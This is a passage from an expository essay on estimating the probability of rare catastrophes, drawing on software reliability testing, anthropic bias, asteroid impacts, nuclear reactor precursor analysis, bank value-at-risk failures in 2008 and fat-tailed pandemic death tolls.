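*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reached a similar result using Bayesian reasoning. It showed that if observers start with no view about a program's reliability and see it run for some time without failing, they should give it an even chance of running for the same time again. An even chance of lasting a billion hours therefore requires a billion hours of failure-free testing, which would take 114 years on 1,000 computers. Yet the target is not excessive,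 because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

Littlewood and Strigini then looked for other evidence that could close the gap:

- A company's past success helps only a little. If all ten of its earlier programs met the target, an observer who began with no opinion of its methods should still see a 1 in 12 chance that the next one won't.
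- Two teams can write separate versions of a program so that one covers for the other, but the versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.
- A mathematical proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and the description may not match the world.

They concluded that even all this evidence together could not establish such extreme reliability for complex software. Software that reliable may exist, but people usually find out only after using many copies for years. American telephone switches, for example, reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes out of service a year until a large outage in January 1990. When a single failure would be a catastrophe, learning through use exposes people to the danger before anyone knows how large it is.

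In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back at their earlier work and found that its basic message still held. Faster computers could simulate far more hours of operation, but the doubt was now whether the simulation was realistic and whether the checking software would notice every failure. They also said they had not set a fixed limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and on how much confidence people require. The same arithmetic applies when makers of driverless cars cite miles driven without a death.

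### When the process changes

The calculations so far assume that the rate of failure stays the same. Littlewood and Strigini's paper describes a test in which the rate fell because programmers corrected a military control program each time it failed. A statistical model put the average time to the next failure at 289 units of running time after 40 failures, and at 1,054 after 130. Dividing the total running time by the 130 failures gives only 572, which would make the program seem to fail nearly twice as often as it did by then.

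In that case the old failures made the program look worse than it was. A change can also make a record too reassuring, for example if a correction introduces a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to gain confidence in a correction except to run the program again for a long time. For pandemics, Beard and colleagues cite David Manheim's argument that crowded cities, global travel and factory farms may have made a catastrophic outbreak more likely than history suggests. The calm years before 2008 were similarly misleading for banks whose models relied on them.

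With 130 failures, an analyst can compare the early part of the record with the later part and see whether the rate changed. A record with no events looks the same whether the danger was constant, falling or rising. The 3.7 per cent bound for nuclear war therefore applies to the average rate since 1945, and to this year's rate only if the danger has not grown. In that time, the number of countries with nuclear weapons has risen from one to nine, and missiles have cut the warning time before an attack from hours to minutes. If the level of danger had changed ten years ago, only the ten years without a nuclear war since then would be evidence about the new level, and the bound would be about 26 per cent a year.

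### Histories that nobody could observe

Nobody can look back on a catastrophe that killed everyone. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that the historical record therefore understates the most destructive risks. In their example, an enormous volcanic eruption has a 50 per cent chance of happening in a given period, and humans have a 10 per cent chance of surviving it. Out of 1,000 such planets, 500 would have no eruption and 50 would have one that people survived. Only one in 11 of the 550 planets that still have people would have an eruption in its past. The true chance of an eruption is 5.5 times that share.

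The gap widens as survival becomes less likely. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that history cannot justify confidence about events that would certainly kill everyone.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replied that the factor of 5.5 is the wrong measure, because it describes what survivors would find if they already knew that the chance was 50 per cent. They are actually trying to estimate the chance from what they find, and their survival is itself evidence that it is low.

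Suppose there are a million dangerous planets, where the chance of an eruption in each period is 50 per cent, and a million safer ones, where it is 1 in 11. On both, people survive an eruption 10 per cent of the time. After 11 periods, about 540 of the dangerous planets will have survivors whose record shows exactly one eruption, compared with about 38,600 of the safer planets. People who find one eruption in 11 periods are therefore about 72 times as likely to live on a safer planet as on a dangerous one, so their record is a fair guide to the rate.

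Thomas also imagines an observer on Mars who would exist whatever happened on Earth. This observer would see the same history of eruptions as people on Earth, and Thomas argues that both should estimate the same rate from it. The argument depends on how people should reason about being one observer and not another, which Thomas expects to remain controversial. But his case seems stronger than the case for the 5.5 factor, because that factor leaves out the evidence that survival provides about the rate.

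Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this bias affects their own bounds. If extinction were very likely each year, the few species that learned to study their past would mostly have done so early and would find a short history behind them. In their simplest model, the bias less than doubles the bounds. It is severe only if species take a nearly fixed time, close to 200,000 years, to learn to study their past, which they consider implausible. Thomas argues that the long record would be good evidence even then.

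The dispute matters little for nuclear war. Under Ćirković and colleagues' formula, the true risk is at most the risk estimated from the record divided by the chance that some people would survive a nuclear war and remember it. If that chance is 90 per cent, the correction raises the estimate by at most 11 per cent.

### How astronomers estimate asteroid risk

Astronomers can largely avoid survivorship bias because they don't have to rely on Earth's past. "AI as Normal Technology" points out that scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can use the relationship between size and frequency to work out how often large ones happen.

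Asteroids collide and break up, which leaves many small pieces for every large one. Impact frequency therefore roughly follows a power law, falling by a constant factor for each tenfold increase in size. The two published rates given earlier, about 9 in 100,000 a year for objects above 140 metres and 1 in 100 million for objects of about 10 kilometres, imply a factor of about 135. On that pattern, an object at least a kilometre wide should hit Earth about once in 700,000 years.

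Extrapolating from small impacts alone would be risky, because going from one-metre rocks to ten-kilometre asteroids takes four tenfold steps. If impacts actually became 200 times rarer at each step, not 135, the estimated rate for the largest asteroids would be nearly five times too high. Astronomers therefore also survey the sky and count the large objects directly. If they found 20,000 objects of some size, and calculated from orbital mechanics that each had a 1 in 250 million chance of hitting Earth in a given year, the rate would be 20,000 ÷ 250,000,000, or 8 impacts per 100,000 years.

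| Evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Observed small impacts | How often small objects hit Earth |
| The power law | The step from small objects to larger ones |
| Sky surveys | The number of large objects, which checks the power law |
| Orbital mechanics | The chance that an object of a given kind will hit |
| Physics and climate models | How large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe |

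Ćirković and colleagues say that scientists now learn more about the impact hazard from searching the sky than from studying craters, although craters could still provide evidence of dark objects that telescopes miss. The Moon preserves its craters better than Earth does, but most of its large ones date from a period of heavy bombardment about four billion years ago, so an estimate based on counting them would greatly exaggerate today's danger.

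Estimating the rate of large impacts does not require a record of past ones, because physics gives reason to expect a stable rate, which an estimate based on history alone would have to assume. The estimate of damage has weaker support, since the survival of civilisation also depends on how people respond.

Near misses can provide further evidence. Beard and colleagues describe an example from Gordon Woo, a specialist in catastrophe risk, in which an asteroid of a certain size has a 0.4 per cent chance of hitting Earth each year. There is a 67 per cent chance of no impact in 100 years, in which case a count of impacts would suggest no danger. But suppose astronomers had seen 40 asteroids of that size pass within ten Earth radii of the planet's centre during that century. A circle of that radius has 100 times the area of Earth's disc, so, ignoring gravity, about one in 100 such objects should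 hit. Forty passes in a century then imply 0.4 impacts, or a 0.4 per cent chance of impact each year.

### Precursors in nuclear power

The asteroid calculation is a simple case of precursor analysis:

catastrophe rate = precursor rate × chance that a precursor leads to catastrophe.

Analysts derived the chance from geometry for asteroids, but for reactors they use a model of the plant. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) traces this work to 1978, when a review of the Reactor Safety Study recommended that the Commission make more use of operating experience. The inquiry into the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which damaged a reactor's core, also called for systematic study of events at plants, and the Commission set up the programme in response.

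Plants must report certain faults and shutdowns to the Commission. In recent years, a contractor has fully reviewed 100 to 200 reports a year and screened out about 85 per cent of them. For the others, analysts can adjust a computer model of the plant to match what happened. They mark the equipment that failed as failed, let the rest fail at its usual rate, and calculate the chance of core damage. If a fault lasted for weeks without causing a shutdown, they calculate how much it raised that chance during those weeks.

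Suppose a storm cuts a plant's outside power and one of its two emergency generators does not start. If the other generator fails 2 per cent of the time, and staff then fail to restore power in time 5 per cent of the time, the chance of core damage is 0.02 × 0.05, or 1 in 1,000. The Commission calls an event a precursor if this chance is at least about one in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000. For a somewhat similar event at the Catawba 2 reactor in 1996, the chance came to 2 in 1,000. The latest significant precursor on the Commission's 2024 list, at Davis-Besse in 2002, involved several faults, including damage to the reactor vessel's lid, and came to 6 in 1,000.

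Hunter (2025), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, counted 74 precursors at American plants from 2015 to 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began. Two of them, both losses of outside power, made up about 65 per cent of the total risk. The following invented probabilities roughly match those shares:

| Precursors in ten years | Chance of core damage for each | Total |
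|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 in 10,000 | 0.00140 |
| 72 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00072 |
| 74 | about 2.9 in 100,000 on average | 0.00212 |

At 7.4 precursors a year, the rate of core damage is 7.4 × 0.000029, or about 0.00021 a year. That is one accident in roughly 4,700 years across all the country's reactors. Without the two worst precursors, the count would hardly change, but the estimate would fall to one accident in about 14,000 years. Analysts therefore learn little about the total risk from the number of precursors alone.

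The method gives an estimate long before there are enough accidents to count, and skeptics can inspect each event and each step in the model. But gaps in the model carry over to the estimate. The Commission did not include earthquakes in all its plant models until 2017, or high winds until 2020. Most of the models still leave out fires or floods that start inside the plant, so analysts have to judge those separately.

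### When the chance of escalation is a guess

The precursor formula can produce almost any result unless a tested model or a physical law constrains its inputs. Martin Hellman's count of three possible triggers of a nuclear crisis in 50 years gives a precursor rate of 6 per cent a year. If one in ten of these triggers leads to nuclear war, the risk is 0.6 per cent a year, but if one in 1,000 does, it is 0.006 per cent.

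We cannot tell from the record which of these figures is right. None of the three events led to nuclear war, but the exact version of the clean-record rule, which is needed for so few cases, gives an upper bound of 63 per cent on the chance that such an event would. Multiplying this by the 6 per cent annual rate of such events gives 3.8 per cent a year, almost the same as the bound from counting quiet years. Counting near misses adds almost nothing without better evidence of how often they escalate.

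The dispute over influenza laboratories was also partly about how likely an infection was to escalate. People who want to use AI incidents as precursors also need some basis for estimating how likely an incident is to escalate.

### Missing reports and lucky escapes

Precursors are useful only if someone records them. American nuclear plants typically don't have to report when one of several duplicate safety systems fails, and the Commission's programme does not review security-related reports. Hunter's list for 2024 includes a generator failure at the Waterford plant that had no event report.

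If half of all precursors go unrecorded and the missing ones are as serious as the rest, the true rate is twice the estimate. The error is larger if people hide the worst ones. Better reporting can make a danger seem to grow when only the number of reports has risen. An earlier report by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission counted 138 precursors in the decade it covered, compared with Hunter's 74. Plants may well have become safer, but the raw totals are not proof of this, because over the programme's history some reactors have closed and the Commission has changed its screening criteria.

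Escaping a near miss is some evidence, though not proof, that the safeguards work, but the near miss is also evidence that such events happen. Suppose an analyst starts with no view about how often Hellman's kind of event leads to war. After three events in 50 years without a war, the analyst's average estimate of that chance is 1 in 5 and the precursor rate is 6 per cent a year, which gives a yearly risk of 0.06 × 0.20, or 1.2 per cent. A fourth event in the same 50 years, again without a war, lowers the estimated chance to 1 in 6 but raises the precursor rate to 8 per cent, so the yearly risk rises to 1.3 per cent.

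The Commission's method guards against this mistake by covering what could have failed as well as what did. NASA's managers had no such safeguard before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on several earlier flights, and managers came to accept the damage because every crew had returned safely. But 24 safe flights could not rule out a failure rate as high as 12 per cent, and on the 25th a seal failed and all seven people on board died.

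## What the failure of bank risk models in 2008 shows

NASA's managers had only 24 flights to judge from, whereas large banks had thousands of days of market prices, made a new forecast every evening and learned the next day whether it was right. The banks' risk figures still failed in the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, when falling US house prices caused heavy losses on mortgages and on the securities that banks had built from them.

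### Value at risk

The banks' main measure of trading risk was value at risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small, stated share of days. A bank with a one-day VaR of $50 million at the 99 per cent level expects to lose more than $50 million on one trading day in a hundred, or about 2.5 of the roughly 250 trading days in a year. At the 95 per cent level, which some banks prefer, losses should exceed VaR on about 12.5 days a year.

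Most banks calculate VaR by historical simulation. They work out what their current positions would have gained or lost on each trading day of, say, the past five years. That gives 1,250 results. The 13th-worst loss is the 99 per cent VaR, because about 1 per cent of the results are at least that bad. The method needs no theory of how prices move, but it works only if tomorrow resembles the days in the sample.

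VaR meets many of the requirements for a defensible number. A bank can state how it calculated the figure, and anyone with its records can count the exceedances, the days when the bank lost more than its VaR. If a 99 per cent VaR is correct and exceedances are independent, the chance of ten or more in a year is only about 1 in 4,000.

### The record in 2007 and 2008

UBS's *Registration Document*, which contains the Swiss bank's 2008 annual report, gives 29 exceedances for 2007 and 50 for 2008, when they occurred on about one trading day in five. The 2008 count excludes the bank's US sub-prime mortgage positions, which it had taken out of the measure at the start of that year. According to *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season*, a report in the trade magazine *Risk*, UBS had no exceedances from 1998 until the third quarter of 2007, when it had 16. The other counts below come from *VaR Exceedances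 at Large Financial Institutions* (2015), the risk-software firm Northstar Risk's collection of figures that banks had filed with the US securities regulator.

| Bank | VaR level | Expected per year | 2007 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBS | 99% | 2.5 | 29 | 50 |
| Credit Suisse | 99% | 2.5 | 9 | 25 |
| Bank of America | 99% | 2.5 | 14 | 2 |
| JPMorgan Chase | 99% | 2.5 | 8 | 3 |
| Bear Stearns | 95% | 12.5 | 27 | no figure |
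| Morgan Stanley | 95% | 12.5 | 15 | 18 |
| Goldman Sachs | 95% | 12.5 | 10 | 13 |
| Lehman Brothers | 95% | 12.5 | 4 | no figure |

Lehman Brothers had fewer exceedances (losses larger than its value at risk, or VaR) than expected in 2007 and went bankrupt in September 2008. The number of exceedances shows whether a bank measured its risk correctly, but not whether it took too much risk. As Northstar Risk points out, a bank that doubles all its positions doubles both its VaR and its losses, so the number of exceedances stays the same.

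In the calm years from 2002 to 2006, by contrast, seven of these firms reported too few exceedances, 12 in total when they should have had about 141. One reason is that banks often counted fees as trading income, which offset some losses. Northstar Risk also suspects that some banks overstated their VaR, because regulators demand more capital from a bank with too many exceedances.

O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, studied confidential daily data from five large US banks. From June 2007, losses exceeded the 99 per cent VaR on 2.7 to 4 per cent of days at three of the banks, 5 per cent at another and 10 per cent at the fifth. Before then, most of the banks had almost no exceedances. Over the whole period, which began in the early 2000s for most of the banks, only one bank's exceedance rate differed significantly from the expected 1 per cent.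 A regulator who looked only at the totals would have judged the other four banks' VaR measures well calibrated, even though nearly all their exceedances came in the crisis.

### Moves of 25 standard deviations

In August 2007 Goldman Sachs's finance chief, David Viniar, explained a 27 per cent fall that year in the bank's flagship hedge fund by saying it had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". A standard deviation measures how far results typically lie from their average. Some commentators took the remark to describe an event that happens once in 100,000 years.

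*How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* (Dowd, Cotter and colleagues, 2008) calculates how often large losses would occur if losses followed the normal distribution, or bell curve. A loss of at least two standard deviations would occur on one trading day in 44, and a loss of at least three on one day in 741. The average wait would be about 14,000 years for a loss of at least five standard deviations, longer than the age of the universe for eight, and about 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years for 25. Dowd and colleagues concluded that the bank was either unlucky beyond belief or incompetent.

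More likely, the bell curve was wrong, or the standard deviation that Goldman had put into it was. Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) applies Bayes' theorem to a similar excuse from 1998, when partners in the failed hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management blamed a ten-standard-deviation event. Suppose an analyst is nearly certain of the bell curve and gives some fatter-tailed alternative one chance in a billion. A ten-standard-deviation loss would occur on one day in 10,000 under the alternative and on about one day in 10²³ under the bell curve. After a single such loss, the analyst should consider the alternative more than ten billion times as likely as the bell curve.

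Viniar's remark does not show which part of the calculation failed. If Goldman had estimated the standard deviation from a calm period and markets had since become ten times as volatile, a move of 25 standard deviations by the old estimate would be only 2.5 by an updated one. Under a bell curve, a move that large happens about once in 160 days. Fat tails and out-of-date data can produce the same surprise, but they need different remedies.

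### Fat tails

The usual model of a fat tail is a power law. Above some size, the chance of a loss greater than x is

P(loss > x) = C / x^α,

where C is a constant and the exponent α sets how quickly large losses become rare. With an exponent of 3, doubling the size of a loss makes it eight times rarer. Under the bell curve, going from five standard deviations to ten makes it about 40 quadrillion times rarer.

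When α is 1 or less, the average loss is infinite. If we sort losses into bands, each covering sizes ten times those of the band before, losses in each new band are ten times as large but 10^α times as rare. Each band therefore contributes 10/10^α times as much to the average as the last one did. When α is 2, each band adds a tenth as much as the one before, so the total stays finite, but when α is 1, every band adds the same amount and the total grows without limit. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, depends on squared losses, which grow a hundredfold from band to band, so it is infinite when α is 2 or less.

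| Exponent α | A loss ten times as large is | Variance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 times rarer | Finite | Finite |
| 1.5 | 32 times rarer | Infinite | Finite |
| 0.6 | 4 times rarer | Infinite | Infinite |

Even when the true average loss is finite, the average of the recorded losses can be far too low. Suppose losses start at $1 million and follow a power law with an exponent of 1.1. The true average is $11 million, but 63 per cent of that comes from losses above $100 million, which make up only one loss in 158. A record of 50 losses has a 73 per cent chance of containing none of these, and the average loss in such records is about $4 million. Most people who relied on a record of that length would therefore greatly underestimate the danger and be unable to tell from their data that they had done so.

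### Loans that default together

A bank can also underestimate the chance of a large loss by treating losses as unrelated. Suppose five borrowers each have a 5 per cent chance of defaulting. If they default independently, the chance that all five default is 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million. If they always default together, because they all work at one factory that may close, the chance is 5 per cent. That is 160,000 times as high, although each borrower's chance of defaulting is the same.

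Before the crisis, banks relied on the partial independence of loan defaults to turn risky mortgages into apparently safe investments. *The Devil is in the Tails* (Donnelly and Embrechts, 2010) describes the process. A bank pools many loans and sells claims on the repayments in slices, or tranches. Holders of the bottom tranche, typically 5 per cent of the pool's value, take the first losses. Holders of the next 15 per cent take the next losses, and holders of the top 80 per cent lose money only once a fifth of the pool has defaulted. Rating agencies could therefore give the top tranche AAA, their highest grade, even when the underlying loans were mediocre. These securities are called collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs, and banks also made CDOs out of the lower tranches of other pools.

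When banks repeatedly pool and slice mortgages, a small error in the estimated default rate can become a large error in the estimated risk. In an example from Marginal Revolution's *The Dark Magic of Structured Finance* (2010), each mortgage is assumed to have a 5 per cent chance of default. If a tranche fails when at least ten of 100 independent mortgages default, its chance of failing is 2.8 per cent. If a bank then pools 100 such tranches and slices them in the same way, the corresponding tranche of the new pool has a 0.05 per cent chance of failing. But if each mortgage's true chance of default is 6 per cent, that chance rises to 24.7 per cent, about 500 times as high. Both calculations treat the mortgages as independent, so they leave out the risk that many default together.

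To allow for that danger, banks and rating agencies commonly used the Gaussian copula, which David Li had introduced to credit markets. An analyst gives each loan a hidden score drawn from a bell curve, and the loan defaults if its score falls below a cut-off. If a loan has a 5 per cent chance of default, the analyst sets the cut-off so that 5 per cent of scores fall below it. The analyst then links the scores with a correlation, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), and simulates how many loans default at once.

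This method is weak because the link between two scores fades in the extremes. With a correlation of 0.5, if one score is among its worst 5 per cent, the other is among its own worst 5 per cent about 24 per cent of the time. For the worst 1 per cent the figure is 13 per cent, and for the worst one in 1,000 it is 5 per cent. For any correlation below 1, this probability keeps falling towards zero as the outcomes get more extreme, which statisticians call a lack of tail dependence. In a financial crisis the link often strengthens instead, and investments that normally have little to do with each other fall together.

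The mortgage ratings also relied on poor inputs, so this flaw was probably not the main reason they failed. According to CNNMoney (2008), analysts assumed that a housing slump in Miami would not coincide with slumps elsewhere, since the country had "never" had a nationwide one. No formula for linking defaults would have given good results with that assumption.

By 2009 Standard & Poor's had downgraded 27 per cent, by value, of the US mortgage securities issued from 2005 to 2007 that it had first rated AAA. Downgraded securities do not necessarily default, and AAA mortgage securities lost less than 6 per cent on average up to 2013. This was still far more than the almost zero losses that buyers of AAA debt had been led to expect. CDOs built from the lower tranches did much worse.

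### Calm data and crowded trades

Historical simulation adjusts slowly when markets change. A bank that reports the 13th-worst result in a five-year sample of 1,250 days as its VaR can suffer a dozen crisis-sized losses before that figure reaches crisis level. UBS used a five-year sample and admitted that it could be slow to react. The five banks that O'Brien and Szerszen studied used between one and five years, and some updated their market data only once a quarter. UBS also blamed a breakdown in the usual relationships between its investments and the hedges meant to offset them, which it could not have predicted from five years of mostly calm data.

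Some economists add that VaR can make a crisis worse. When markets become volatile, every bank's VaR rises, and banks that have reached their VaR limits must sell. Their sales push prices down and volatility up, which forces more sales. O'Brien and Szerszen doubt that this feedback was strong in 2007 and 2008. The banks' VaRs rose together, but over months, which seems too slow to set off a rush of selling.

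There is better evidence that mortgage lenders reacted to the ratings. Banks designed CDOs to make the top tranche as large as possible while still qualifying for AAA. The rating agencies advised on these designs and then rated them, a conflict of interest that Donnelly and Embrechts count among the causes of the crisis. A bank that sold its whole pool of mortgages had less reason to check whether borrowers could repay, and lending standards fell. Borrowers in the new pools were therefore riskier than those in the records of earlier loans, partly because investors trusted models built on those records.

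### Whether better models would have worked

Defenders of financial mathematics reply that banks chose bad models when better ones were available. Donnelly and Embrechts say that academics and practitioners had exposed the Gaussian copula's flaws many times before the crisis. The economist Joseph Stiglitz warned in 1992 that banks selling on their loans were ignoring correlation and the possibility of falling prices. Northstar Risk finds it hard to understand why large firms kept using simple historical simulation when methods that give more weight to recent data were widely used.

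O'Brien and Szerszen put this defence to the test by recalculating each bank's VaR with GARCH, a standard method that updates the forecast of volatility every day:

tomorrow's variance = a + b × today's variance + c × (today's surprise)².

In a GARCH model, a large unexpected loss today raises the VaR estimate for tomorrow. Had banks used this method before the crisis, their losses would have exceeded VaR on about 0.9 per cent of days, close to the intended 1 per cent. During the crisis, losses would have exceeded VaR less often than they did with the banks' own models, and not in clusters, but still too often. For the three banks that did best, the GARCH VaR averaged only about two-thirds of the loss that they exceeded on 1 per cent of days.

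Models with fatter tails did only moderately better for those three banks, and they did worse than the bell-curve version for the two with the most extreme losses. One of them treated the huge losses as isolated accidents, which are expected under a fat tail, so it did not raise its volatility forecast enough for the following days. Another model, which explicitly allowed for sudden jumps, also adjusted too slowly.

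Longer samples would have included older crises, which a bank needs to prepare for rare disasters, but they would also have made risk estimates slower to adjust to new losses. When O'Brien and Szerszen applied simple historical simulation to the banks' past profits and losses, one year of data gave slightly more accurate figures than two, because it gave recent losses more weight.

Stress tests avoid this conflict because analysts choose a disaster, such as a 30 per cent fall in house prices, and calculate what the bank would lose. UBS ran stress tests before the crisis and relied on them more during it, though it warned that real market moves could be worse than any it had imagined. A stress test also gives no probability, and nobody can count how often it was right.

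The defence is therefore partly right. Banks could have measured their risk much better with methods they already knew, and analysts did not need to assume that house prices would never fall everywhere at once. But even the better models understated the risk when it was highest.

### Expected shortfall

VaR also has a defect that better forecasting could not fix. It gives the loss at which the worst days begin, but not how large the losses on those days are. Two portfolios can both have a 99 per cent VaR of $10 million even if, on days when losses exceed that amount, one loses $12 million on average and the other loses $500 million.

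Expected shortfall is the average loss on the days beyond the VaR, so it is $12 million for the first portfolio and $500 million for the second. It also treats diversification more sensibly than VaR does. Suppose a loan has a 0.8 per cent chance of losing $100 million. Its 99 per cent VaR is zero, because the chance of a loss is below 1 per cent. Two independent loans like this have a 1.6 per cent chance of at least one loss, so their combined VaR is $100 million. A bank relying on VaR would conclude that splitting its money between two borrowers was more dangerous than lending twice as much to one of them.

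In 2016 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank capital, announced a move from VaR to expected shortfall, measured under stressed market conditions. It also stopped assuming that a bank could sell any investment within ten days, and set longer periods for those that are hard to sell. The BIS, which hosts the committee, lists January 2023 as the effective date of the current version. Regulators still count VaR exceedances to check banks' models. Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty* reports that the bank incurred the penalty in 2025 after US tariffs unsettled markets.

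The change makes banks consider their worst losses, but it also makes them estimate an average from very few observations. If losses beyond the VaR follow a power law with exponent α, expected shortfall is α/(α − 1) times the VaR. The multiple is 1.5 when α = 3, 3 when α = 1.5 and 11 when α = 1.1, and expected shortfall is infinite when α is 1 or less. A small error in the exponent can therefore cause a large error in expected shortfall. O'Brien and Szerszen found that their estimates of expected shortfall were reasonably close to the banks' actual average losses before the crisis but too low during it.

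### Deaths in pandemics

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, argue that pandemic deaths have a much fatter tail than most financial losses. They collected 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median toll in this sample is 76,000 and the average is 4.9 million. The Black Death, at about 137.5 million, accounts for more than a third of all the deaths. They estimated a tail exponent of about 0.62, which would make the theoretical mean infinite.

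An infinite average is impossible in practice, because no disease can kill more people than there are. Cirillo and Taleb therefore stretched the scale so that a toll equal to the world's population, H = 7.7 billion, becomes infinite. With L as the smallest toll considered, a toll of Y becomes

Z = L − H × ln((H − Y)/(H − L)).

This hardly changes the recorded tolls. The Black Death's toll rises from 137.5 million to about 139 million, whereas a toll of 7 billion would become about 18 billion. They fitted a power law to the stretched figures above 200,000 deaths, then converted the result back to the original scale. This gave an average of 20.1 million deaths for epidemics above that size, compared with 13.9 million in the record. For all epidemics, the average was 7 million instead of 4.9 million.

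They also checked whether poor historical data could explain the result. They randomly changed every toll by up to 20 per cent and, separately, dropped up to seven epidemics, and the exponent stayed below 1 each time. These checks don't test whether a power law was the right choice.

Álvaro Corral (2020) questioned that choice in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*. He fitted the same 72 tolls with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the toll follows a bell curve and the average toll is always finite. The log-normal fitted the full record significantly better than a power law did, and the two were equally good only for the 21 largest epidemics. When Corral simulated 72 epidemics from the log-normal, they passed Cirillo and Taleb's main tests for a fat tail, as the real ones had. The power law's estimated exponent also rose as he left out smaller epidemics,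 which should not happen with a true power law.

Corral is right that 72 epidemics cannot show that the average death toll is infinite, and Cirillo and Taleb concede in a footnote that more data might make it finite. But if deaths are capped at the world's population, the curve Corral fitted implies an average of about 14 million per epidemic, twice Cirillo and Taleb's estimate and nearly three times the average in the record. Both analyses suggest that the record understates the average, but their estimates differ because they depend on epidemics larger than any that has happened.

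The banks relied on averages and on samples from calm periods. These mistakes are easy to repeat with pandemics, wars and other catastrophes whose largest cases dominate the total, and they are harder to discover there. A bank tests its VaR 250 times a year, so UBS knew within months that its figures were wrong, but a forecaster of great pandemics might wait centuries to find out. Asteroids are an exception, since astronomers can count the large ones.

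*On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020), a follow-up that Taleb co-wrote, argues against giving a single expected death toll for a pandemic. A claim about frequency is easier to support. Five of the 72 epidemics killed more than ten million people, which is about one every 490 years. That rate is the same whether the worst of them killed 100 million or 200 million, and whichever curve fits the tail. Applying it today assumes that the present resembles the past, but three of the five began after 1850.

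## Whether a chain of estimates holds together

The best-documented attempt to calculate a catastrophe's probability from the probabilities of smaller failures was for American nuclear reactors, which have since run long enough to allow a rough check on the result.

### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated American reactors, polled experts about a very severe accident and put its probability at around one in a million per reactor per year. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* quotes the Commission's admission that "no one knows now or will ever know the exact magnitude" of the risk. In the 1960s a contractor calculated the chance of a major accident as between one in 100 million and one in ten quadrillion a year. *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016), a history of the subject, points out that at the lower figure a reactor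 would run for 700,000 times the age of the universe before such an accident. The Commission rejected the figures and attributed the error to the difficulty of estimating failures that share a cause.

It tried again in 1972, with Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in charge. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. Rasmussen's team used event trees to trace thousands of paths from a first failure, such as a burst pipe, to a melted core. They used fault trees to work out how often each safety system would fail, from data on pumps, valves, pipes and human mistakes.

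The team estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation, which meant a 1 in 200 chance each year once the country had 100 reactors. They thought their accident probabilities might be wrong by a factor of five either way. American plants had then run for about 200 reactor-years without a melt. By the clean-record rule, this showed only that the rate was below about 1 in 67 per reactor-year, so the team's much lower estimate rested almost entirely on the model.

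After complaints from Congress, the new regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, asked seven experts led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the work. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. They were sure that its error was "greatly understated", but couldn't say by how much. Rasmussen's team had often had too little data, had used some faulty statistics, and had no good way to quantify failures with a common cause. But the team had also made some cautious assumptions and had not counted operators' ability to improvise.

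Lewis and colleagues still considered the method sound. They praised the study team for showing which kinds of accident mattered most, and complained that regulators were paying too little attention to human error and small leaks of cooling water. In January 1979 the Commission's chairman, Hendrie (1979), told Congress in a statement that the Commission no longer regarded the study's overall risk figure as reliable. Its staff could still use the estimates to compare designs.

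Ten weeks later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and cooling water leaked out. The control panel wrongly indicated that the valve was closed, the operators shut off pumps that the reactor needed, and part of the core melted. Rasmussen's team had warned that small leaks could destroy a core, at a time when most safety work was about large pipe breaks. They had also predicted that the plant would contain most of the radioactivity, and it did. But they had not drawn a path in which operators misread an instrument and turned off the pumps. (They had analysed a different design of reactor.)

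The team had also identified a total loss of electrical power as a serious danger. American regulators did not adopt a rule on it until 1988. In 2011 a tsunami cut the power at the Fukushima plant in Japan, and three reactor cores melted.

### The estimate against the record

About 100 American reactors running for about 50 years gives roughly 5,000 reactor-years, with one melted core.

| Basis | Chance of a core melt per reactor per year |
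|---|---|
| No melts in 200 reactor-years, 1975 | Below about 1 in 67 |
| Rasmussen's estimate | 1 in 20,000 |
| Rasmussen's estimate with its stated error | 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
| One melt in about 5,000 reactor-years | 1 in 5,000 |
| Range that one melt leaves plausible | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

If the true rate were 1 in 20,000, there would be a 22 per cent chance of at least one melt in that time, so the record does not refute the estimate. The timing of the accident fits less well, because American plants had run for only about 400 reactor-years by March 1979, which at Rasmussen's rate gave a 2 per cent chance of a melt. Early plants may have been more dangerous than he thought and later ones safer, partly because the industry learned from the accident. A larger official study in 1990 reached similar results to Rasmussen's but found the plants somewhat safer.

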